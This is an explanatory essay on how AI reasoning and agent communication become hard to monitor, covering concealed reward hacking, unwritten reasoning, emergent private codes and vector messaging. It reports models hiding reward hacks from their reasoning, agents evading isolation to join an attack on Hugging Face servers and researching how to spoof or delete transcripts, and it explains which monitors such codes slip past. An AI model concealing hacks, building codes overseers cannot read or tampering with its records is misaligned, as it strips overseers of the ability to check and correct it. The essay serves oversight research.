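Grading the content of reasoning can teach a model to leave things out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 on an experiment about reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly. The experiment used a small training run that was not part of any production model. With direct pressure on the reasoning, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

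A language-consistency reward is less risky in this respect, because a model's reasoning can satisfy it and still describe a hack in plain English. Developers who want readable reasoning therefore have a reason to reward its form without rewarding or penalizing its content.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Early results on reinforcement learning were fairly reassuring. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning did not appear to make monitoring harder at the scales tested. If length itself helps a monitor, shortening the reasoning may make it harder to monitor even when every word is readable.

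The outlook was worse by November 2026. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang, Low and colleagues, examined two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor. One is solving problems without a chain of thought. The other is controllability, or how well a model can change what its chain of thought shows when told to.

Wang and colleagues found that models were better at reasoning without writing when their base model had lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. They call reasoning without writing and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

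The link with perplexity is awkward because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. A plausible explanation is that human text often omits intermediate steps. To predict the next number after "47 × 36 =", a model has to do the multiplication in its layers, and a model that does this more often will have lower perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all leading companies to publish their figures. A correlation across models can't isolate the cause because newer models also tend to differ in size, data and design.

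draganover also cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If the 60-layer model described earlier ran all its layers twice, it could take 120 steps before writing anything. Such a model could use shorter reasoning without losing accuracy, but more of its work would happen where a monitor could not read it. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI bases key evidence of Astra's alignment on monitoring its reasoning.

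The evidence on controllability is less consistent. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability was low and fell quickly with more post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and with longer thinking. It considered this good news because a model that can't control its reasoning might also be unable to disguise it. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. This doesn't strictly contradict OpenAI's result, but it means that developers can't count on further training to keep controllability low. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote much of the BabelTele in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, has very strong control over its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

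Shortening can reduce monitorability directly, but further training may repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one of them through compression, and trained them further with a reward for reasoning that was informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. The reward needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. The reward doesn't require ordinary language either, because shorthand can carry just as much information about an answer as a paragraph of English.

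## How cooperating agents develop unreadable codes

BabelTele and the notations that Pei and colleagues evolved both began with a request for compact text. But partners who repeat a task often shorten their messages even when nobody asks them to. In 1986 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave pairs of students matching sets of 12 abstract figures made from tangram pieces. One student described the figures in order, and the other, who could not see the first student's set, arranged cards to match. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time. The describers used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about 8 in the sixth. One describer first called a figure a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater".

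The short name worked because the partner remembered the long one. Several of the figures looked like people, so a newcomer who heard only "the ice skater" might have picked the wrong card.

### Why repeated messages get shorter

Suppose one agent tests a building's water system and another operates the valves. The tester's messages might change like this:

| Round | Message |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Please close valve 4, wait ten minutes and tell me the pressure." |
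| 2 | "Close valve 4 again, wait ten minutes, report pressure." |
| 5 | "Valve 4, same as before." |
| 12 | "4" |

Because the job repeats, agreeing on a short form can be worth the effort. Feedback makes it safe to try one, because a misunderstanding soon shows up as a missing reading or the wrong valve, and the tester can go back to a longer message. Both agents can also refer to earlier rounds. The tester also needs a reason to stop writing full sentences, such as a need to save time or tokens.

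The context in the formula for an ideal code includes the earlier rounds. By round 12 the operator expects the same test on one of, say, eight valves, so the message has to carry only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which fit in a single digit. Anyone who sees only round 12 can read the digit but can't tell that it calls for a ten-minute wait and a pressure report.

### The alien rescue

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in this position. It is an open-source platform that records everything the agents send each other and lets researchers repeat a run. By default, the agents cannot execute code or reach anything outside the platform. Elias Stengel-Eskin, a computer scientist, led the project with Simon Kirby, who studies how human languages evolve.

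Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post by the project's leaders for its funder, describes their main scenario. A Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger at its side who knows nothing of Veyru medicine is on the telephone with a doctor who does. The doctor cannot see the patient, so the stranger has to report symptoms and reactions while the doctor gives instructions. The Veyru gets worse if they take too long.

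The agents started in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a report from the Indian news site Ummid, describes an experiment in which an instruction that began as a full English sentence shrank to "@D8fB" after several rounds. The other agent understood the string and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode anything, and they had no reason to hide their messages. Codes also formed in another game, Spot the Differences, so the effect doesn't depend on the alien medicine task.

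Five characters cannot carry a whole sentence to a stranger. Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a sentence of 100 letters carries about 100 bits, while five characters from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard can carry at most 33. A partner in the middle of the task needs far less, because they already know most of what the sentence would tell a stranger. If a doctor can choose among 8 remedies, 6 faces of the cube and 10 doses, there are 480 possible instructions. Picking one takes about 9 bits, so two characters are enough.

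The agents developed codes only when they were under pressure to communicate efficiently and ran on the most capable current models. They also needed a stage between rounds, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call a "postmortem", when they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.

The codes were not fully spontaneous, since the researchers gave the agents a postmortem in which they could agree on them. If two agents first agree on a convention in English, an outside reader may be able to use the record of that discussion to decode their messages, at least until the agents start holding the discussions in code too.

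Agents at work can meet all three conditions. Tokens and time cost money, and engineers often have agents review a finished job and save notes for the next one. Model strength is the condition most likely to become easier to meet, because cheaper models keep matching what the best ones could do a year or so earlier. Schmidt Sciences cites the shorthand that agents developed during the Hugging Face intrusion as an example outside controlled experiments, but calls it a single data point.

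### New languages or encoded English

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the resulting languages as compositional and morphologically productive. In a compositional language, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts. Morphological productivity means that speakers can build new words from smaller pieces, as English speakers built "unfollow". The codes also differed so much from the English the models had learned that people could not understand them.

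Encoded English could have some of the same properties. If two agents replaced every English word with a character and kept the word order, the result would be compositional because English is. The case for a new language would be stronger if the code divided up the situation differently from English, for instance by using one symbol for a pairing of sound and colour that has no English name. The case would be weaker if the agents could expand every string into the English sentence it had replaced. It is still unclear whether the code is better described as a new language or as encoded English. Encoded English would be easier to oversee because every message would correspond to a readable sentence.

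Machines may sometimes need distinctions that no human language makes. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI Agents Can Spontaneously Form a Vocabulary*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes agents built by researchers in Brussels and Namur. These agents invented words for data such as the chemistry of wines and measurements of distant planets, and adjusted the words according to whether communication succeeded. The method worked on 37 datasets. People can work out what the words mean because the designers tied each one to a prototype that can be traced back to the sensor data, a link that a string like "@D8fB" lacks.

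### Names for flags and photographs

The efficiency of a private code is easier to measure in a simpler game. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), two models that can process images get the same ten pictures in different orders. The sender describes one, and the receiver has to pick it out. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Each reported result is an average over 300 rounds.

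When the senders used natural language, they hardly ever invented words unless they had to describe a picture in a single word. Under that limit, GPT-4o produced "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat" for photographs, "blorple" for a flag, and "Varok" and "Zylo" for computer-generated scenes of geometric shapes. The Qwen model never invented words.

Carmeli and colleagues then told GPT-4o to develop a concise language for the ten pictures and gave the receiver the sender's lexicon. When the pictures were flags and the descriptions were about ten characters long, the receiver picked the right picture 89% of the time with the invented language and 79% with natural language of the same length. Each figure comes from 300 rounds, so the gap is more than three times its standard error. The invented language also did better on photographs at every length, but the researchers do not report a consistent gain on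 the geometric scenes.

The sender wrote its lexicon in one step and the receiver read it, so a written lexicon can replace the experience agents would otherwise share over many rounds. A receiver that did not know about the special language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the geometric scenes. Part of the difference may be that some invented words are easier to guess than others. For example, anyone looking at ten photographs could match "Surfdog" to one of them, but would have no clue which one "Varok" described.

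In another condition, the sender had to develop a language that the receiver could use but an overseer could not interpret. Sometimes the receiver did not get the lexicon and had to make up its own from the same pictures. Two copies of GPT-4o still succeeded with up to 71% of flags and 60% of photographs, about 30 points better on average than the best pairs of different models. Carmeli and colleagues infer that similar models can partly work out each other's codes. With BabelTele, models had no such advantage when reading their own writing. This is probably because every model can already interpret the symbols BabelTele borrows, while an invented name depends more on the particular model that invents it.

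The experiment used older models following explicit instructions, so it provides little evidence about what agents do unprompted. It does show that a private vocabulary can be more useful than English when length is severely limited.

### What agents remember

Conventions last only if the agents keep track of them. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, tested several kinds of memory by having two copies of GPT-5.4 mini play a game with eight objects. Each object was red or blue, a circle or a square, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender had to indicate one of them with a string of three symbols from a set of three, which allowed 27 different messages. The rules barred natural language, and both agents learned the right answer after every round.

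Every agent could see the last 20 rounds. The table shows what each version added and how often the receiver chose correctly. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Added memory | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared table of successful messages, compiled by the program | 72% | 83% |
| None | 40% | 66% |
| A private notebook, rewritten every round | 55% | 65% |
| A private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 39% | 53% |
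| The same list with a note on general rules | 50% | 46% |

Each figure averages only three runs, and results often varied by ten points or more between runs, so the notebook and no added memory were about equal by the end. The lists did worse because nothing removed outdated entries, which accumulated alongside newer ones that contradicted them. Talebirad and colleagues had hoped the general note would record insights such as which position in the string stood for colour, but by round 30 it was repeating the agents' instructions instead.

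The notebook helped more with vocabularies of other sizes. With 25 possible messages, agents with notebooks reached 87%. Agents without them did best with moderate-sized vocabularies and got worse once there were more codes than they could keep track of from the last 20 rounds. Coordination was most fragile with eight messages for eight objects, perhaps because a pair that began with a bad assignment had no spare messages for repairing it. One theory had predicted that this size would be ideal because the code would have no slack.

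By the last 50 rounds, the agents without added memory had a code in which 75% of the objects shared their usual message with at least one other. They could still succeed because the receiver saw only four candidates. Suppose two objects share a message and one of them is the target. The other three candidates come from the seven remaining objects, so the lookalike is present in 3/7 of rounds. A receiver that guesses between the two is wrong half of those times:

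error rate = 3/7 × 1/2 ≈ 21%

The agents could therefore get 79% right even if every object shared its message with one other object. Without seeing the candidates, someone with a complete dictionary of the code would not know which object a message meant. A log of messages is not enough to decode such a conversation, because the meaning also depends on what both agents could see.

GPT-5.4 mini invented codes despite being a small model, whereas GlossoGen found them only in the strongest models. The two results are compatible because Talebirad and colleagues ruled out English and told their agents to develop consistent conventions, while the agents in GlossoGen could keep using English. It seems to take a stronger model to abandon a language that works than to invent a code when no language is available.

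An auditor trying to read the agents' messages might look in their notebooks. Each agent could write up to 150 words there about the conventions it was using, so a log that includes these notes contains at least part of the key to the code. The notes may be incomplete or out of date, as many of the list entries were, so the auditor would have to check them against what the agents did.

### How new agents learn a code

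A code that only two agents can use disappears when one of them is replaced. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that newcomers could learn an established code from seeing it in use, and that they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models could learn codes that they could not have invented, so one capable agent might be enough to start a code that many weaker agents then use. The researchers expect new languages to be rare at first, but to spread and keep changing.

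Learning from use favours codes with regular parts. Suppose objects have three features with two values each. A code with an unrelated signal for every object has 2³ = 8 signals to learn, while a code with one piece per value has 2 × 3 = 6 pieces. With ten features, the first code has 1,024 signals and the second has 20 pieces. A newcomer who has learned the pieces can also understand combinations it has never encountered.

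Talebirad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which language models passed an artificial language from one generation of learners to the next. The language began with an unrelated signal for each object and developed a regular structure. They cite an argument by Kirby and others that learning alone does not produce this structure, because the easiest language to learn would have one word for everything. The language must also distinguish between objects.

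Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of neural networks to play an image-identification game in which every network both spoke and listened (*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*). More conventional languages, those with more agreement within the group, were easier to learn, which gives them an advantage when agents pass them on. These networks did not start with a human language, but *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* (Quadir) describes groups of language models that also settled on shared conventions just by interacting.

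The codes most likely to spread are therefore the easiest for an outsider to learn. An analyst who could see the messages, the situations in which they were sent and the results that followed might learn a code the way a new agent does. An analyst with only the messages would have much less information to learn from.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

Agents can also develop codes through training. OpenAI researchers brought this about deliberately in *Learning to communicate* (March 2017) by placing cooperative agents in a simple world and giving them goals they could best achieve by communicating. A few months later, it happened by accident at Facebook. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained bots on several thousand negotiations between people over how to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each side. The bots then practised against each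 other, with rewards for good deals but none for keeping to English.

When both bots learned from this practice, their messages became repetitive strings that scored well but looked like nonsense. One widely quoted message began "balls have zero to me to me to me". A good score doesn't prove that the repetitions had a consistent meaning, because a bot may have learned to respond to a few words and ignore the rest.

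Lewis and colleagues addressed this by letting only one bot keep learning. Its partner was fixed after it had learned to imitate people, so it could not learn what an odd new phrase meant. The learning bot therefore had much less to gain by drifting from human language.

The researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training and continued their work. News stories misreported this as a panicked shutdown of an AI with a secret language. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how Dhruv Batra, then a visiting researcher at the laboratory, tried to correct them.

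Keeping a partner's parameters fixed would not be enough for today's agents. It worked in 2017 because the partner bot could learn new meanings only through training. A current language model can learn a code from the messages in its context window while its parameters stay the same, as both agents did in Talebirad and colleagues' game.

### Codes that need shared history

BabelTele looks at least as strange as many of these codes, but a model that has never seen it can usually read it because all these models learned symbols such as `π` and `⇒` from human writing. A fresh copy of the same model lacks the earlier rounds needed to interpret "@D8fB". Pei and colleagues' notations are closer to BabelTele, since each comes with a written description that any model can read.

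Perplexity does not separate the two, because both kinds of text are hard to predict. A better test would give the messages to a fresh model twice, once alone and once with the earlier rounds:

dependence on history = accuracy with the earlier rounds − accuracy with the messages alone

If the model answers 85% of questions with the earlier rounds and 30% without them, 55 points depend on the history. For BabelTele, the difference should be close to zero. Carmeli and colleagues measured something similar for a written lexicon, using unaware receivers. These receivers lost 10 to 40 points, which suggests that codes can fall anywhere between the extremes.

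A model that expands shorthand into prose may therefore fail on such a code, and the failure may be hard to notice. When GPT-4 tried to restore the compressed problem about fruits, it filled the gaps with a plausible list of its own. A model expanding "@D8fB" without the earlier rounds might likewise invent a sensible medical instruction.

Missing history also makes it harder to replace an agent. Schmidt Sciences lists this among its safety concerns, noting that a person cannot take over from an agent whose previous exchanges they can't understand. A new model could learn the code by using it, but it might make mistakes until then. A code that depends on history can also look ordinary. Baronchelli (2026) reports in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that agents in the simulated towns of Emergence World gave ordinary phrases local meanings, which spread without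 any instruction.

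## Ordinary words that acquire private meanings

The agents in GlossoGen replaced English with strings like "@D8fB", which are visibly not English. Agents can also keep English words and change what they mean. The sentence "Three cold hands read the paper" uses only common English words, but in one simulated town, where agents called independent reviewers "cold hands", it would mean that three reviewers with no stake in the result had checked the work.

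### Calling an object "red" when it has no colour

*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes work with Henry Price and others on how such meanings form. In one experiment, populations of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although nobody had given them any information about colour. Within the group, "red" was only a name for one of the objects, but a person reading the transcript would naturally conclude that the object was red.

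The researchers then ran 20 new populations and compared the words that agents used in the final 20 rounds. Baronchelli reports that two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for two agents from different populations.

The 63% alone would be weak evidence that agents learn from each other, because copies of one model have the same favourite words and might agree anyway. Agents in separate populations also have those favourites but have never exchanged a message, so the 47-point difference measures what agents picked up from their own group.

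Comparing populations raises a problem, because nothing about the objects shows which one in population A corresponds to which one in population B. Suppose that each population has three objects and names them like this:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | red | green | blue |
| Population B | green | blue | red |

The objects' numbers are arbitrary. The two populations never agree when objects with the same number are compared, but they agree every time if A's object 1 is paired with B's object 3, A's 2 with B's 1 and A's 3 with B's 2. Six objects allow 6! = 720 such pairings between two populations, and Baronchelli and colleagues used the one that gave the most agreement. This could only raise the figure for different populations, and they made no such adjustment to the figure for a single population.

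The populations probably had largely different sets of words, since agreement between them reached only 16% after matching. If they had all used the same six words and merely assigned them differently, matching would have brought agreement close to 63%. Even within a population, two agents used different words for the same object more than a third of the time.

A convention is private only if it could have turned out differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) uses this variation between runs as one of its criteria, and reviews experiments in which two agents gained 100 points for choosing the same name and lost 50 for choosing different ones. Groups reliably agreed on a name, but they favoured certain words. In a follow-up with a choice of two words, every run settled on the same word once the population passed a certain size. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand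 simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. Above it, an outsider who knew the model could predict the word without seeing the conversation.

### Names in towns and on Moltbook

Agents also coin names without being given a naming task. Baronchelli and colleagues tracked new names through 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit. Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, puts the number of active agents on Moltbook at about 185,000.

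Agents coined many names in all of these places, but few came into wider use. Agents were more likely to adopt a name the more often they saw it, and adoption was highest near the agent who coined it. Shorter names were more likely to catch on in the towns and on Moltbook.

A group doesn't need a leader to settle on a word. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a simple model of the process called the naming game:

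1. Two agents meet at random. One names an object with a word from its own list, or invents a word if the list is empty.
2. If the other agent has the word on its list, both agents delete all their other words for the object.
3. If not, the other agent adds the word to its list.

Each success removes competing words, so the successful word is more likely to be used at the next meeting. The group begins with many words and ends with one, even though no agent sees what the whole group is doing.

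The names that spread within hours in the towns were mostly for tools and proposals. An agent could build a tool and propose it, and once the town voted to register it, any agent could use it by name. Agents built 50 tools this way, and 29 of them were used by at least eight of the ten agents in their town. After agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names appeared.

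A phrase can also become part of a tool. "Clean null" became a result code, so an auditor can look up what the code requires. "Cold hands" has no such definition, so its meaning depends only on how agents use it.

About half of the widely adopted names from Moltbook's first two weeks reappeared months later, in April or after. However, *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), which compared Moltbook with eight Reddit communities, found that words on Moltbook persisted without their meanings becoming fixed. A name's frequency is therefore not enough to show that agents agree on its meaning.

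### "The ledger remembers"

The best-known examples come from Emergence World, a simulation built by the New York company Emergence. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026), published in the Spanish newspaper El País, describes its second run. Emergence put ten agents in each of eight towns for 16 days and gave them more than 120 tools, along with real news and New York's weather. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mixture of models.

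One agent began using the phrase "the ledger remembers" as a warning, and others repeated it and eventually stopped explaining it. By the end, agents had used it about 5,000 times. If all of those uses came from the ten agents of one town, each agent used it about 31 times a day on average.

Outsiders agree on roughly what the phrase means but not on the details. Fernández de Lis explains it as a warning that no action would go unpunished, and Baronchelli as a warning that past actions would count against you. According to SmarterArticles, it meant that the town recorded what agents did, that others would consult those records, and that reputation builds up over time. An agent that expects punishment may behave differently from one that is building a reputation. The towns had a reputation system, which gave agents a practical reason to talk about records and trust.

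Emergence's researchers worked out what several other expressions meant:

| Expression | Town's model | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean null | GPT-5.5 | A verified absence of a signal, which counts as evidence | 863 |
| name-first | Claude Opus 4.8 | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your own name to it | 1,065 |
| cold read | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

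They could not work out "mouthless action-change" or "True Kintsugi". Early in the run, the share of messages they could not understand rose to about 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole experiment. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a human comparison. A stranger reading an engineering team's internal chat might also fail to follow much of it. Emergence ran each town only once, so the differences between towns may have come from chance events early in the run rather than from the models.

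A popular phrase doesn't necessarily make messages hard to understand. SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers" to an agent running on a Mistral model, and the Mistral town was one of the two that people found easiest to follow.

### Secret language or jargon

News organisations described the results as a secret language. El País said in its headline that agents had invented a language "to shut humans out". Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) followed a day later. In February, people had been similarly alarmed by reports that agents on Moltbook wanted an encrypted channel where people couldn't observe them. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compared that alarm with the stories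 about Facebook's negotiating bots.

Baronchelli argues that nobody has shown that the Emergence agents used a new language or wanted to keep people out, as headlines claimed. Some of their messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. To show that agents were hiding something, researchers would need evidence of a motive, such as messages becoming more obscure when agents expected people to read them.

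SmarterArticles argues that the messages were dense jargon, not a cipher. One Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase is baffling to a reader who doesn't know that a "cold read" is a check by somebody with no stake in the outcome. It means that the paper improved with each of three independent reviews.

The argument is weaker for another quoted message, "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a charge for holding on to something, such as money or a ship, and to ghost someone is to stop replying to them. A reader can look up every word and still not know what the valve was. SmarterArticles considers the parts recoverable, but Fernández de Lis lists the message among those that the researchers could not decipher. Outsiders could invent a plausible reading, but they couldn't check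 it without the transcripts, which Emergence had not fully released when the stories appeared.

People form conventions in much the same way. In 2015, Centola and Baronchelli showed pairs of people a face, asked each person to name it, and rewarded them when they chose the same name. In groups where anyone could be paired with anyone, one name spread until everybody used it. When people could be paired only with certain others, different names could survive in different parts of the group.

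*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied 1,201 usernames that agents chose for themselves on a wiki, such as Sector61ScoutJan12. The names were built from 256 distinct pieces, such as "Scout", used 4,128 times in total. This pattern fits a model in which newcomers mostly copy pieces from the last 30 names and occasionally invent one. The same model describes how people's first names come in and out of fashion.

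Comparing the messages to human jargon makes the Emergence results less mysterious but doesn't make the messages easier to supervise. A new employee can ask a colleague what an expression means and usually has months to learn it. Within days, people were unable to follow two-fifths or more of the messages in three of the towns.

### Names on an unsanctioned message board

The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a vocabulary while doing something no one had authorised. According to *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another during evaluations, and they had no messaging tool. They began communicating anyway, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

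On the agents' message board, one agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another gave the name to a system that recorded each reset of their environment. Agents posted HOLD or VETO when they wanted others to delay or drop an action that affected shared infrastructure. When some agents impersonated others, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

An English speaker can guess what most of these names refer to, but it is harder to tell how much force they had. HOLD might be an order that every agent obeyed or a request that most ignored. Baronchelli writes that such terms acquired practical force, which a reader can learn only from what agents did after someone posted one.

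The conventions helped agents organise the attack once it was under way, but Baronchelli doesn't treat the conventions as its cause. They could have helped with legitimate work in the same way. A monitor that flagged every invented name would raise many false alarms, because agents in the simulated towns also used invented names for ordinary tools.

### Learning to read "Claudish"

People can learn unfamiliar usage if they see enough of it. Programmers have nicknamed the dense English of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and similar tools "Claudish". An agent might write "The release is gated on a byte-identical build", which means "We can't release this until a second build produces exactly the same file." Agents also often use "load-bearing" to describe a part that other things depend on.

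In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that these expressions already existed in various technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and unusually close together. People who haven't spent much time with coding agents find the result surprisingly hard to understand. Deng built a translator and a small dictionary for them.

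With practice, readers can understand such messages immediately, without asking the agent to explain them again. Deng now catches himself describing things as "byte-identical", and hears other people in technology use the same expressions. This is one researcher's experience, not a test of comprehension, but people routinely learn the jargon of a new job.

Claudish is easier to learn than the language of the towns. Its words have public meanings, and the style is similar from one conversation to the next, so a programmer who learns it on one project can use it on another. A reader who learns what "red" means in one guessing-game population would usually have to start again with the next. Someone who oversees hundreds of short-lived groups may not have time to learn each group's vocabulary before the group finishes its work.

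### What readability scores and word lists miss

The Dale–Chall formula gives "Three cold hands read the paper" almost the lowest score possible. The sentence has six words, all of them on the list of familiar words, so only its length counts:

0.0496 × 6 ≈ 0.3

Text that scores below 5 is supposed to be easy for a child of nine or ten. BabelTele averaged 16.7. The formula correctly rates the sentence as easy to read, but it can't detect that an outsider would misunderstand it.

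Perplexity would give some warning at first, because "cold hands" is an odd thing to say about a review. But a model given the whole conversation soon assigns the phrase a high probability, so the warning fades unless the monitor measures each message without the earlier ones. By the thousandth time an agent writes "the ledger remembers", the word "remembers" carries almost no surprisal after "the ledger".

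A list of permitted words would block "@D8fB" but not "red", "hold" or "cold hands". Even with a certified vocabulary, in which each word has an agreed definition, somebody would need to check that agents kept to the definitions. Software that counts unusual phrases could find "name-first" after a few dozen uses, but it would probably overlook "red" because the word is common in English.

Actions provide a separate source of evidence. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses them to find private meanings in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and a hint may state only a colour or a number. The researchers calculate how often a play should fail if players take every hint literally, then compare that with how often it does fail:

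convention gap = predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

Suppose a hint tells a player that a card is red, and as far as the player knows, it is equally likely to be any of four red cards, only one of which is safe to play. A player who knows only the colour should fail 75% of the time when playing it. If players in this position fail only 15% of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points, and the hint must have conveyed more than the colour. It may have come to mean "play this card now". In real games, the average gap rose from 1.57 points for the lowest level of AI player to 21.68 for the highest.

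Hanabi's rules define exactly what a hint literally means. Nobody can calculate such a baseline for "clean null", so an auditor has to propose possible meanings and look for cases where they predict different actions. For example, a clean null might require three independent tests, or only one. Claims with five tests fit both definitions, so the auditor would have to find a claim that had passed a single test and see whether agents accepted it. To learn whether HOLD was an order, the auditor would need a case where an agent had a strong reason to continue.

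This kind of check only works if the agents can't change the record of their actions. Baronchelli notes that Microsoft's safety report calls for independent evidence of what agents do, and that agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.

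## Messages sent as vectors instead of text

In latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers directly to another. This leaves no words for an auditor to search for, unlike a private phrase such as "cold hands". Researchers who work on it expect it to be faster than text and to lose less of what the sending model has computed.

### What a model discards when it writes

A model writes each token in four steps:

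1. It passes the text so far through its layers, which produce a vector for the latest position, perhaps 4,096 numbers long.
2. It turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. A program picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities.
4. The model takes the chosen token as its next input and starts again.

Suppose a model is reporting which pump has failed and gives "A" a probability of 0.55, "B" 0.40 and "C" 0.05. If the program picks "A", a second model reading the message can't tell that "B" was almost as likely. The sender could express this doubt in text by writing "probably A, possibly B", but that takes more tokens.

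Some information disappears even before the second step. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) cites evidence that about halfway through its layers, a model has added facts it already knows to its representations of the people and places in a text. For example, when a model reads about the Acropolis, its vectors at that stage may encode the fact that the Acropolis is in Greece. The later layers keep mainly what helps to predict the next word, so this fact may be lost if it doesn't help with that prediction.

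### What agents can pass instead

The simplest latent message is an activation, which is a vector computed by one of the sender's layers. The receiver inserts it into its own computation, for example in place of one of its own activations.

A sender can also pass its stored attention state, called the key-value cache, or KV cache. At every layer, a model computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. The key helps determine whether the token is relevant to later tokens, and the value contains the information passed to them. The model stores both so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again. A second copy of the model that receives this cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's text itself.

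### Storage and usable information

A vector has room for far more than a token does. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each:

One token: log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits at most
One vector: 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits of storage

By this count, one vector can store as much as about 3,900 tokens. But storage capacity is only an upper limit on how much a reader can learn from a message. For example, a photograph of a note with the word "yes" on it may take up millions of bits but give the reader only the answer to one question.

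Ramesh and Li describe a case where a vector carries no information. Two copies of a model that read the same prompt compute the same vector, so if one sends it to the other, the receiver could have predicted all 65,536 bits.

The receiver must also be able to use what it gets. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of 18 latent communication designs, Liu (2026) warns that "representation richness is not the same as useful information". A larger message can even do harm if the receiver's layers encode information differently from the sender's.

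Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* that reasoning in vectors could be 377 times as efficient as text for one 8-billion-parameter model. They base this figure on how much text it would take to express the vectors without loss. A receiver may not need all of that detail, for example if it only needs to know which pump failed.

### Three designs and their results

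Liu classifies designs by what the sender passes, which of its layers connect to which of the receiver's, and how the receiver combines the message with its own state. The table compares three designs on these points: Ramesh and Li's, Zou and colleagues' LatentMAS, and Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues' *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025).

| | Ramesh and Li | Du and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
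|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender passes | One vector from layer 26 | A last-layer vector for every token of a plan | The KV cache from every layer |
| Where it goes | Layer 26, replacing the vector for the receiver's last token | The receiver's input, between two markers | The matching layer, ahead of the receiver's own cache |
| Training needed | None, or one simple mapping per pair of models | An adapter and the receiver | None |
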